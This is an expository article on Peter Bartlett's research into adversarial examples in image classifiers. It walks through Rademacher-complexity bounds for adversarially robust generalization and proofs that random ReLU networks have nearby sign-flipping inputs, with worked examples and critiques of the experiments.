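# Peter Bartlett on adversarial examples and adversarially robust generalization

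## What was known about adversarial examples by 2018

Peter Bartlett is a professor of computer science and statistics at the University of California, Berkeley. The Australian Academy of Science describes him as a pioneer of statistical learning theory, which studies when a rule learned from a sample of data will also work on new data. He has co-written two papers on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model's output changes a lot, typically to a wrong answer.

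Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, ask why a model that withstands adversarial changes on its training data often fails to do so on new data. Their paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, ask why adversarial examples exist, studying neural networks whose weights are random, as they are before training.

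### Small changes and wrong answers

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) contains a much-reproduced example. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labeled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and his coauthors computed the gradient of the model's loss (a number that measures how wrong its answer is) with respect to the input, and moved every input value by 0.007 in whichever direction raised the loss. The change is about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and a person cannot see it. GoogLeNet labeled the new image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Szegedy and other coauthors had reported the phenomenon earlier, and had also found that several models that differ in design and training data often misclassify the same altered image.

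Any claim about robustness needs a limit on the size of the change an attacker can make. Three norms are commonly used to measure that size. The $\ell_1$ norm of a vector is the sum of its absolute entries, the $\ell_2$ norm is its Euclidean length, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is its largest absolute entry. For the vector $(3,-4)$, these norms equal 7, 5 and 4. The perturbation size $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in the chosen norm. An $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.007 lets the attacker change every pixel by 0.007 at once, as in the panda image.

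That freedom matters a great deal in high dimensions. A linear model, for example, multiplies each input coordinate by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who moves each coordinate by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by $\varepsilon$ times the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights. If there are 10,000 coordinates and the weights have average magnitude 1, moving each coordinate by only 0.007 shifts the output by 70.

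Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks fail for the same reason. Earlier guesses had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. They pointed out that engineers build networks from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. The most common part of this kind is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise: $\rho(t)=\max\{t,0\}$. A ReLU network alternates multiplication by a matrix of weights with this operation,

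$$f(x)=W_L\,\rho(W_{L-1}\,\rho(\cdots\rho(W_1x)\cdots)),$$

and as long as the same units stay switched on, $f$ is a linear function of $x$. Their evidence was experimental. A single step along the sign of the gradient, which would be the ideal attack on a linear model, made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of altered images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. This supports the linear account without proving it. Proofs that deep networks with random weights have adversarial examples came later: Daniely and Schacham gave one in 2020 for ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before, and Bartlett and colleagues extended the result in 2021 to networks of constant depth with a wide range of layer widths.

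### Adversarial training and its generalization gap

The main defense is adversarial training, which means training a model on the worst perturbed version of each training example. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem. For training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$, a loss $L$ and an $\ell_\infty$ attacker, the learner solves

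$$\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(f(x_i'),y_i).$$

The attacker maximizes the loss by finding the allowed input $x_i'$ on which the model does worst, and the learner chooses the model that minimizes the average of these worst-case losses.

In general, nobody can solve the attacker's problem exactly for a neural network. Mądry and colleagues approximated the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at a random point within the allowed range, takes a small step along the sign of the gradient, moves back inside the range if the step has left it, and repeats. To test this, they restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that attacks using gradients will not find points with much higher loss, though they acknowledged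 that it cannot rule out an isolated point with higher loss that gradients do not lead to.

Their trained networks resisted attack much better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. The MNIST network still classified 89.3% of test images correctly under the strongest attack they tried. The CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, but 45.8% under a 20-step attack with $\varepsilon = 8$ on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

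Yin and colleagues report that a ResNet, a widely used type of deep image network, trained on CIFAR-10 with the method of Mądry and colleagues reached about 96% accuracy under attack on the training images but only 47% on the test images. The high training accuracy rules out a failure to solve the min-max problem in training as the explanation for the low test score. A model's robust generalization gap is its error under attack on new data minus its error under attack on its training data. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) defines it equivalently, as robust accuracy in training minus robust accuracy in testing. Here the gap is about 49 percentage points. It has since narrowed. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, reached 70.69% on the test images, which means a gap of at most about 29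 points. *Does Order Matter* (2026) still lists robust generalization as a persistent challenge.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of experiment in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* and saw the same pattern. Their CIFAR-10 network classified almost all training images correctly even under attack, but its accuracy under attack was about 50 percentage points lower on new images. Without an attacker, the same network classified about 87% of test images correctly. On MNIST, the gap between training and test accuracy under attack was small, so the gap depends on the data as well as on the attacker.

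### Measuring how much a class of models can overfit

Learning theory had a tool for questions of this kind. If a class of functions is so flexible that some member of it will match almost any labels, including random ones, then a good fit to the training data is weak evidence of anything. Rademacher complexity turns this into a number. It measures how well the functions in a class can match random plus-or-minus labels on a given sample. For a class $H$ and a sample $S=\{z_1,\dots,z_n\}$,

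$$\mathfrak{R}_S(H)=\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma\left[\,\sup_{h\in H}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\,h(z_i)\right],$$

where each $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the supremum picks the function that agrees best with those signs, and $\mathbb{E}_\sigma$ averages over all the ways the signs can fall.

A case with two data points and one weight can be worked out by hand. Let the points be $z_1=1$ and $z_2=2$, and let the class contain the functions $h(z)=wz$ with $w$ between $-1$ and $1$. There are four sign patterns.

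| $\sigma_1$ | $\sigma_2$ | $\sigma_1 z_1+\sigma_2 z_2$ | Best $w$ | Largest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $+1$ | $+1$ | $3$ | $1$ | $3$ |
| $+1$ | $-1$ | $-1$ | $-1$ | $1$ |
| $-1$ | $+1$ | $1$ | $1$ | $1$ |
| $-1$ | $-1$ | $-3$ | $-1$ | $3$ |

The largest sums average 2, and dividing by $n=2$ gives a complexity of 1. If $w$ can range from $-5$ to $5$, every entry in the last column is five times as large and the complexity becomes 5. More data lowers the complexity because random signs tend to cancel. With 100 points all equal to 1 and $w$ again between $-1$ and $1$, the complexity is about 0.08.

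The standard source for the measure is Bartlett and Mendelson's *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (2002). Their definition uses a factor of $2/n$ instead of $1/n$ and takes the absolute value of the sum, so it gives 2 for the two-point example. Yin and colleagues use the formula above.

The complexity matters because it limits how far test error can exceed training error. Write $R_n(f)$ for the average loss of $f$ on the $n$ training examples, $R(f)$ for its expected loss on new data, and $L_F$ for the class of losses that the functions in $F$ produce. If losses lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every $f$ in $F$ satisfies

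$$R(f)\ \le\ R_n(f)+2\,\mathfrak{R}_S(L_F)+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The guarantee must hold for every function in the class because a learner chooses $f$ after seeing the data, so a guarantee for one function fixed in advance would be of no use. Uniform convergence means that training error is close to true error for all functions in a class at once.

The proof of the bound uses a second, imaginary sample of the same size as a stand-in for new data. Swapping an example in the real sample with its partner in the imaginary one leaves the probabilities unchanged, so multiplying the differences between partners by random signs doesn't change the average. This turns the largest gap between true and training error into a Rademacher complexity, with a factor of 2 because there are two samples. The square-root term accounts for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample. It is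 small for large $n$ because changing one example can shift the largest gap by at most $1/n$.

The same inequality holds when $L$ is the loss after the attacker has acted. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and $\delta=0.05$, the square-root term is about 0.02, so the gap of 0.49 requires the losses under attack to have a complexity of at least about 0.23. Losses between 0 and 1 can never have a complexity above 0.5, so the network class must have been very flexible under attack.

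The inequality gives only an upper bound on the gap, so a large complexity allows a large gap but does not imply that the trained model has one. Yin and colleagues cite a companion result that the largest gap in the class is of the same order as the complexity, but this describes only the worst function in the class. They also note that for deep networks, the standard complexity measures had often produced bounds too loose to be informative, even with no attacker.

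What keeps the complexity of a network down? In the two-point example it was the limit on $w$, and Bartlett had found something similar for networks two decades earlier. Bartlett (1996), in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important than...*, studied networks of sigmoid units (smooth units with bounded output) in which the absolute weights entering each unit sum to at most $A$. For a network with $\ell$ layers, $n$ inputs and $m$ training examples, he showed that the excess of the misclassification rate over an estimate from the training data shrinks at the rate

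$$(cA)^{\ell(\ell+1)/2}\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{m}},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $c$ is a constant. The number of hidden units does not appear, so a very large network with small weights can generalize from fewer examples than it has weights. The limit $A$ is a limit on an $\ell_1$ norm, the same norm that governs how far an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can move a linear model.

### Two theorems that seemed to disagree

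By 2018 there were two precise results on whether an attacker increases the amount of data needed for learning. In one, Schmidt and colleagues proved that an attacker can. They considered two classes of points in $d$ dimensions, drawn from spherical Gaussians centered at $\theta$ and $-\theta$. Here $\theta$ has length $\sqrt d$, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of up to a small constant times $d^{1/4}$. Without an attacker, a single labeled example is enough to build a linear classifier with at most 1% error. Against an $\ell_\infty$ attacker with a fixed $\varepsilon$ of at most 1/4, the number of examples needed grows like $\sqrt d$, up to a logarithmic factor.

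A rough calculation shows where $\sqrt d$ comes from. Suppose the learner multiplies each of $n$ examples by its label ($+1$ or $-1$) and averages them to get a weight vector $w$. Then $w$ equals $\theta$ plus noise of about $d^{1/4}/\sqrt n$ in each coordinate. This noise is harmless on ordinary new inputs, where the classifier's score in favor of the right answer is about $d$. But an attacker can lower the score by $\varepsilon$ times the $\ell_1$ norm of $w$, and the noise alone contributes about $d\cdot d^{1/4}/\sqrt n$ to that norm. To keep the loss of $\varepsilon d^{5/4}/\sqrt n$ below $d$, the learner needs $n$ to be at least of order $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$.

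No other method would do much better than averaging. Schmidt and colleagues proved that any learning algorithm, linear or not, has a robust error close to one half when given fewer than a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples. The result depends on the distribution. In a second model, where every coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$, linear classifiers again need many more examples under attack, but rounding each coordinate to $\pm1$ before classifying removes the need for extra examples. MNIST images are almost pure black and white, which may be why the robust gap there was small.

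Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They measured complexity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can do this for three points but not for four, and linear classifiers in $d$ dimensions have VC dimension $d+1$. To account for an attacker, they replaced each classifier with a corrupted version that keeps its label at points where the attacker cannot change it and counts as wrong everywhere else. For a linear classifier, the points that always count as wrong form a band along the boundary. They proved that the corrupted linear classifiers still have VC dimension $d+1$, whichever of the three norms limits the attacker. For other classes, they built some examples in which an attacker makes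 the VC dimension arbitrarily larger and some in which an attacker makes it arbitrarily smaller.

Both theorems are correct. A VC guarantee must hold for every distribution of data, and for linear classifiers it requires a number of examples roughly proportional to $d$, with or without an attacker. The Gaussian problem needs one example in the standard setting and about $\sqrt d$ under attack, both well below $d$. The guarantee also compares the learned classifier only with the best linear classifier under the same attack, which may itself perform poorly. Yin and colleagues concluded that the VC result could not explain why robust generalization was hard in practice. They studied how an attacker affects Rademacher complexity instead, because it usually depends on the norms of the weights and the data, whereas the VC dimension usually depends on the number of parameters.

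## 2018–2019: how an attacker raises the complexity of learning

Yin and colleagues first studied linear classifiers, for which the best $\ell_\infty$ attack has an exact formula, and then extended part of the result to neural networks.

### The worst attack on a linear classifier

A linear classifier with weights $w$ gives an input $x$ the score $\langle w,x\rangle=\sum_j w_jx_j$ and predicts $+1$ or $-1$ according to its sign. If $y$ is the correct label, the product $y\langle w,x\rangle$ is positive when the prediction is right. The loss falls as this product rises, so the attacker wants to make it as small as possible.

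As in the earlier example of a linear model, the best attack moves every coordinate by $\varepsilon$, here in whichever direction lowers the product. Each move takes away $\varepsilon|w_j|$, which gives

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} y\langle w,x'\rangle \;=\; y\langle w,x\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_1 .$$

The deduction is the same for every input, because it depends only on the weights.

### How much complexity the attack adds

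Yin and colleagues considered all weight vectors with $\|w\|_p\le W$, where $\|w\|_p=(\sum_j|w_j|^p)^{1/p}$ and $p\ge 1$. Let $q$ be the number for which $1/p+1/q=1$, so $p=2$ gives $q=2$ and $p=1$ gives $q=\infty$. Write $F$ for the class of ordinary scores and $\tilde F$ for the class of scores after the attack. Their main theorem holds for any sample $S$ of $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions:

$$\max\left\{\mathfrak R_S(F),\; c\,\varepsilon W\frac{d^{1/q}}{\sqrt n}\right\}\;\le\;\mathfrak R_S(\tilde F)\;\le\;\mathfrak R_S(F)+\varepsilon W\frac{d^{1/q}}{\sqrt n},$$

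where $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The attacker never lowers the complexity, and the upper bound is correct to within a constant factor.

The $\sqrt n$ comes from the random signs in the definition of Rademacher complexity. Since the attacker's deduction $-\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ is the same on every example, it helps a function match the signs only if more of them are negative than positive. Among $n$ random signs, the numbers of positives and negatives typically differ by about $\sqrt n$.

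To make this exact, let $u=\sum_i\sigma_iy_ix_i$ and $v=\varepsilon\sum_i\sigma_i$. The class must then maximize $\langle w,u\rangle-v\|w\|_1$. The best $w$ gives each weight the same sign as $u_j$, which turns the expression into $\sum_j|w_j|(|u_j|-v)$. It puts no weight on coordinates where $|u_j|$ is below $v$. By Hölder's inequality, the maximum is $W$ times an $\ell_q$ norm, so

$$\mathfrak R_S(\tilde F)=\frac Wn\,\mathbb E_\sigma\big\|(|u|-v)_+\big\|_q ,$$

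where $(t)_+=\max\{t,0\}$ applies to each coordinate. Without an attacker $v=0$, and the formula gives $\mathfrak R_S(F)=\frac Wn\mathbb E_\sigma\|u\|_q$.

For the upper bound, each coordinate of $(|u|-v)_+$ is at most $|u_j|+(-v)_+$. A vector with $(-v)_+$ in all $d$ coordinates has $\ell_q$ norm $d^{1/q}(-v)_+$, and the average of $(-v)_+$ is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt n/2$. For the lower bound, whenever $v$ is negative every coordinate is at least $|v|$, so the norm is at least $d^{1/q}|v|$. By Khintchine's inequality, the average of $|v|$ is at least $\varepsilon\sqrt{n/2}$, and by symmetry the negative values contribute half of that. The complexity also can't fall below $\mathfrak R_S(F)$, because flipping all the signs turns $v$ into $-v$ and leaves $|u|$ unchanged, and the average of $(|u_j|-v)_+$ and $(|u_j|+v)_+$ is at least $|u_j|$.

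The published proof makes a small error by using the absolute value of $|u_j|-v$ instead of its positive part, which overstates the maximum when $v$ exceeds $|u_j|$. The theorem still holds after the correction, with $c=1/(2\sqrt2)\approx0.35$, and the added term in the upper bound is half as large.

The table gives the term $\varepsilon Wd^{1/q}/\sqrt n$ for $\varepsilon=0.1$, $W=1$ and $n=1000$. The values of $d$ are the dimensions of square images with 14, 28 and 56 pixels on a side.

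| Dimension $d$ | $p=2$ | $p=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 196 | 0.044 | 0.003 |
| 784 | 0.089 | 0.003 |
| 3136 | 0.177 | 0.003 |

Whether the added term matters depends on the data. For $p=2$ and inputs of Euclidean length $R$, the complexity without an attacker is at most $WR/\sqrt n$, and the attack adds a term of order $W\varepsilon\sqrt d/\sqrt n$. Since $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ is the Euclidean length of the largest perturbation, the added term matters more when this length is large relative to $R$. If typical pixel brightness stays the same as images get larger, $R$ also grows like $\sqrt d$, so the ratio $\varepsilon\sqrt d/R$ doesn't change.

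### Why an $\ell_1$ limit helps, and what it costs

An attacker who can change each input coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$ can shift a linear classifier's output by up to $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. If the only constraint on the weights is $\|w\|_p\le W$, the largest possible $\ell_1$ norm is $Wd^{1/q}$, where $1/p+1/q=1$. A classifier reaches this maximum when all its weights have the same absolute value. For $p=2$, that value is $W/\sqrt d$, so the $\ell_1$ norm is $W\sqrt d$. The maximum grows with $d$ for every $p$ above 1, but stays at $W$ for $p=1$ because the constraint then limits the $\ell_1$ norm itself.

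The growth therefore comes from a mismatch between the norm that limits the attacker and the norm that limits the weights. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) gives a bound for a single ReLU unit and an attacker limited in any $\ell_r$ norm, with an added term of $\varepsilon W\max(1,d^{1-1/r-1/p})/(2\sqrt n)$. If the $\ell_2$ norm limits both the attacker and the weights, this term does not depend on the dimension $d$.

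Yin and colleagues suggested that limiting the $\ell_1$ norms of weights might improve robust generalization. But the $\ell_1$ ball of radius $W$ is a much smaller class than the $\ell_2$ ball of the same radius. A classifier with $k$ equal non-zero weights and an $\ell_2$ norm of $W$ has an $\ell_1$ norm of $W\sqrt k$. The $\ell_1$ ball needs that larger radius to include it, which raises the attack term to $\varepsilon W\sqrt{k/n}$. On 784-pixel images with the numbers above, this term is 0.016 for a task that needs 25 pixels. For a task that needs all 784, it is 0.089, which is no improvement over the $\ell_2$ limit.

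### Several classes and neural networks

With $K$ classes, a linear model has one weight vector per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The attacker can shrink the lead of class $y$ over class $y'$ by $\varepsilon\|w_y-w_{y'}\|_1$. Yin and colleagues proved an upper bound on the error under attack in terms of a margin $\gamma$, the lead that a training example needs in order to count as safely correct. The attack contributes

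$$\frac{2WK}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt K\,d^{1/q}}{\sqrt n}.$$

This again grows with $d$ unless $p=1$, but they proved no matching lower bound. The bound is also very loose. For ten classes, 784 pixels, $p=2$, $W=\gamma=1$ and the earlier values of $\varepsilon$ and $n$, this term alone is 5.6, while an error rate can't exceed 1.

For ReLU networks, they limited the product of the layers' spectral norms to $r$. The spectral norm of a matrix is the most by which it can stretch a vector. If $X$ is the matrix of training inputs and $\|X\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, the class of scores under attack satisfies

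$$\mathfrak R_S(\tilde F)\ \ge\ c\,r\left(\frac{\|X\|_F}{n}+\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac dn}\right).$$

The proof uses the fact that the class of networks contains linear classifiers. Because $t=\rho(t)-\rho(-t)$, two ReLU units with weights $w$ and $-w$ can compute $\langle w,x\rangle$ exactly. The two layers have spectral norms $\sqrt2\|w\|_2$ and $\sqrt2$, so the class contains every linear function with $\|w\|_2\le r/2$. The linear theorem with $p=2$ then gives the $\sqrt d$ factor.

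Yin and colleagues contrasted this with an upper bound for the standard setting, by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, that depends only logarithmically on the dimension. The earlier bound also assumes a limit on the sum of the Euclidean lengths of each matrix's rows, so the two results concern different classes of networks. The contrast still holds, because the two-unit networks easily satisfy that extra limit. But the lower bound uses only networks that behave linearly, so it doesn't show what depth or nonlinearity adds.

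Upper bounds are harder to obtain for networks, because finding the worst attack means maximizing a function that may have many local peaks. For networks with one hidden layer, Yin and colleagues replaced the true loss under attack with a surrogate loss that is computable and never smaller than the true one. They built it from a method by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang that bounds the attacker's gain by solving a semidefinite program. Such a program optimizes over matrices with no negative eigenvalues and can be solved in polynomial time.

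The surrogate subtracts a penalty from the network's margin, and the penalty depends on the weights but not on the input. As in the linear case, the penalty can therefore help match random signs only through the surplus of one sign over the other, which is about $\sqrt n$. If the absolute entries of the first weight matrix sum to at most $b_1$, and the lengths of the second matrix's rows sum to at most $b_2$, the attack adds a term of order $\varepsilon b_1b_2/(\gamma\sqrt n)$, which contains no power of $d$. However, $b_1$ bounds a sum over all the hidden units, so it tends to grow with the width of the network. The guarantee also includes the surrogate's error on the training data, which can be high even for a robust network if the semidefinite bound is loose.

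### A more optimistic concurrent paper

Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, independently derived almost the same upper bound for linear classifiers. For an $\ell_\infty$ attacker, their added term is $\varepsilon M_1/(2\sqrt n)$, where $M_1$ is an assumed limit on the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights. They concluded that generalization under attack "should not be impossibly difficult" for binary classification. The two papers agree mathematically, and the dimension $d$ is missing from Khim and Loh's formula because they limit the $\ell_1$ norm directly. If only the $\ell_2$ norm is limited, to $M_2$, then $M_1$ can be as large as $M_2\sqrt d$. They proved no lower bounds.

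Khim and Loh treat networks of any depth. They imagine an attacker who can choose a different perturbation for each path from the input to the output, a construction they call the tree transform. This attacker is at least as strong as the real one, so a guarantee against it also holds against the real one. The number of paths is the product of the widths of the hidden layers, or 10,000 for two layers of 100 units, and Khim and Loh thought the method required too much computation for large networks. They also compared the resulting loss with the semidefinite surrogate on a network with three inputs and two hidden units. Either loss can be smaller, depending on the output weights and the input.

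### Experiments on MNIST

Yin and colleagues tested their results on MNIST. They trained linear models against the exact worst-case attack, using 1000 randomly drawn training images to make the robust generalization gap easier to see. They added a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, $\lambda\|W\|_1$, to the training objective. Over 10 runs for each combination of $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$, the gap shrank as $\lambda$ rose. They found the same for a ReLU network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, trained on the full dataset and attacked with PGD.

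These experiments support the claim that the penalty reduces the gap between test and training error, but a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a more robust model. A very large $\lambda$ would push all the weights to zero, and the model would then do equally badly on training and test images. Users care about error under attack on new data, but the paper's plots show only the gap.

In another experiment, with $\lambda=0$, they changed the size of the images and found that the gap grew with the dimension. They enlarged images from 784 to 3136 pixels by replacing each pixel of value $a$ with a $2\times2$ block of pixels of value $a/2$. They shrank images to 196 pixels by replacing each $2\times2$ block with one pixel equal to the square root of the sum of the four squared values. Both operations preserve the image's Euclidean length, which they considered a fair basis for comparison.

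But halving the pixel values while keeping $\varepsilon$ fixed also makes the attacker stronger relative to the image. For a linear model, a short calculation shows that this accounts for the whole effect of enlargement. Suppose the model on the enlarged image gives the four copies of pixel $j$ the weights $w'_{j1},\dots,w'_{j4}$. Its score is

$$\sum_j\frac{x_j}{2}\sum_{k=1}^4w'_{jk}=\langle w,x\rangle,\qquad\text{where } w_j=\frac12\sum_{k=1}^4w'_{jk}.$$

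So it gives the same score as a model with weights $w$ on the original image. The attacker's deduction is

$$\varepsilon\sum_{j,k}|w'_{jk}|\ \ge\ \varepsilon\sum_j\Big|\sum_kw'_{jk}\Big| = 2\varepsilon\|w\|_1,$$

with equality if the four copies have weights of the same sign. Setting each of them to $w_j/2$ achieves this and leaves the $\ell_2$ norm unchanged. The enlarged task at $\varepsilon$ is therefore the original task at $2\varepsilon$. Gradient descent even follows the same path in both, if the copies start with equal weights.

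The result is consistent with the theorem, in which doubling $\varepsilon$ has the same effect as quadrupling $d$ when $p=2$. But the experiment can't separate the effect of a higher dimension from that of a stronger attack. Enlarging the images would have made no difference if Yin and colleagues had halved $\varepsilon$ along with the pixel values. Shrinking the images discards detail, so the equivalence isn't exact in that case, but the pixel value in a uniform block doubles, which makes the attack relatively weaker.

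Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, enlarged MNIST images by repeating pixels. They asked how susceptible even the best possible classifier must be, not how large the gap is. They proved that for an $\ell_2$ attacker, this minimum susceptibility is the same at every image size if the perturbation grows in proportion to the image's Euclidean length. In their experiments, classifiers without adversarial training became easier to fool as the images grew. With adversarial training, each doubling of the image's side doubled the perturbation that a classifier could withstand, as the theorem predicts. Classifiers for CIFAR-10, which has 3072 dimensions, were far more susceptible than classifiers for MNIST images enlarged to 3136 dimensions. Shafahi and colleagues attributed the difference to the complexity of the images.

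### Slow uniform convergence and failed learning

A lower bound on Rademacher complexity shows that uniform convergence is slow, but the function a learner picks may still generalize well. Yin and colleagues acknowledged that their lower bound concerns complexity and not generalization. They said that the complexity can be a tight bound on generalization "in many settings", but did not show that adversarial training is one of them. Their lower bounds also apply to scores, and a loss that levels off for very high and very low scores can have a lower complexity than the scores.

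When the noise in the Gaussian problem of Schmidt and colleagues is at its largest permitted level, an attacker raises the number of examples needed from one to about $\sqrt d$ but barely changes the complexity. Inputs then have a length of order $d^{3/4}$, and the best classifier with $\|w\|_2=1$ has a margin of about $\sqrt d$. Relative to that margin, the complexity is of order $d^{1/4}/\sqrt n$ without an attacker, and the attack adds only about $\varepsilon/\sqrt n$. A guarantee from uniform convergence therefore needs many more than $\sqrt d$ examples even without an attacker, although one example is enough to learn the task.

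Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found a similar failure in the standard setting. They constructed problems in which gradient descent trains linear classifiers and neural networks that generalize well, but uniform convergence guarantees almost nothing. This holds even if the class considered contains only the low-error classifiers that gradient descent produces. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) adds that uniform convergence might still work when training includes explicit regularization, such as a penalty on large weights. Yin and colleagues' experiments use this kind of regularization, with an $\ell_1$ penalty.

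*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that in ordinary classification, uniform convergence is necessary for learnability under every possible distribution, even though it may fail to explain how one algorithm generalizes on one distribution. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that it is no longer necessary when there is an attacker. A proper learner must output a function from the class it is studying, as adversarial training does, whereas an improper learner may output any function. They found a class with a VC dimension of at most 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly, however many examples it has.

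Their construction starts with points so far apart that the attacker's regions around them don't overlap. Each function in the class outputs $+1$, the correct answer, everywhere except at one spot near each of several chosen points, and no two functions are wrong at the same spot. If every function is wrong somewhere, a proper learner must choose where to be wrong, and its training examples contain no information about points it hasn't seen. For any sample size, Montasser and colleagues built a class of this kind in which every proper learner has an error under attack above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, although some function in the class has no error. An improper learner can avoid this error by taking a majority vote of any three functions. At most one is wrong at any spot, so the vote is correct everywhere.

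They also proved that some improper learner succeeds for every class with finite VC dimension and every kind of attacker. It trains robust classifiers on many small subsets of the data and combines them by majority vote. The number of examples in their guarantee can be exponential in the VC dimension. For linear classifiers, it grows roughly like $d^2$ when a perfectly robust classifier exists, but the vote is unnecessary in that case because, by the result of Cullina and colleagues, minimizing the training error under attack needs fewer examples.

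## 2021: why random ReLU networks have adversarial examples

The 2019 paper is about how an attacker affects learning from data. In 2021, Bartlett and colleagues studied ReLU networks with random weights, without any data or training. They fixed a single input $x$ and asked how far an attacker must move from it, in $\ell_2$ norm, to change the sign of the network's output. This setting has no correct labels, so an adversarial example is a nearby input on which the output has the opposite sign from the output at $x$.

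### A random linear function

The simplest random network has no hidden layers and computes $f(x)=\langle w,x\rangle$, where the weights are independent Gaussians with variance $1/d$. Take $d=10{,}000$ and an input of length 100, so that a typical coordinate has size 1. The output is Gaussian with variance $\|x\|^2/d=1$, so its size is about 1. The gradient is $w$, whose length is also about 1. An attacker who moves the input a distance $t$ along the gradient changes the output by $t\|w\|$, so moving a distance of about 1, which is 1% of the input's length, flips the sign.

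A move of the same length in a random direction would change the output by only about 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues described this effect for linear models, but linearity alone doesn't make the attack easy. If $w$ had length 1 and pointed in the direction of $x$, the output would be 100 and the attacker would have to move $x$ a distance of 100. Random weights help the attacker because a random direction in 10,000 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any fixed $x$, so the output is small compared with $\|w\|\,\|x\|$.

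For a function that is only approximately linear near $x$, the distance is roughly $|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|$. This estimate is reliable if the gradient barely changes over that distance.

### Shrinking layers, then a single hidden layer

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, studied random networks of constant depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They showed that, with probability approaching 1 as the input dimension $d$ grows, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) flips the sign of the network's output within a distance of order $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ from the input $x$, up to logarithmic factors.

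Their proof shows that the gradient stays long everywhere near $x$. The gradient of a ReLU network is a product of its weight matrices, with zeros in place of the weights of units that are off. Daniely and Schacham call a matrix $c$-surjective if the image of the unit ball contains a ball of radius $c$. A random matrix with far fewer rows than columns is $c$-surjective for some constant $c$, even if one deletes a large fixed fraction of its columns. The layers have to shrink because a matrix with more rows than columns can't be surjective. A product of $t$ $c$-surjective matrices is $c^t$-surjective. The gradient is such a product with a single row, so its length is at least $c^t$. Gradient flow must therefore keep changing the output until the sign flips. The gradient may turn along the way, so the proof doesn't need the function to be nearly linear.

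The result holds for any fixed nonzero input, and hence for most inputs from any distribution. Shafahi and colleagues had instead derived adversarial examples from how inputs are spread out in space, an argument that applies to every classifier. Daniely and Schacham argued that cases where some classifier is robust are more interesting, since people solve the same tasks without being fooled.

They conjectured that the shrinking layers were unnecessary. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved this for most widths in networks with one hidden layer,

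$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt k}\sum_{j=1}^k a_j\,\rho(\langle w_j,x\rangle),$$

where each $a_j$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. They also showed that one gradient step of length about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ is enough. For ReLU units, the width $k$ must be at least of order $d\log^2 d$ and well below $\exp(d^{0.24})$.

One step suffices because the gradient changes only when units switch on or off, and few do. With $d=10{,}000$ and $\|x\|=100$ again, a step of length 1 perpendicular to $x$ rotates the input by about 0.01 radians. A unit switches if the boundary between its "on" and "off" regions passes between the old and new inputs, which has probability $0.01/\pi$, or about 0.3%. The units that switch change the gradient by about 8% of its length.

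This calculation applies to a direction chosen before the weights, but an attacker chooses the direction after seeing them. Bubeck and colleagues therefore had to bound the change for all directions at once. For smooth units, they could use the second derivative, whose size is of order $1/\sqrt d$ up to logarithmic factors. The gradient then stays nearly constant until the distance moved is comparable to $\|x\|$.

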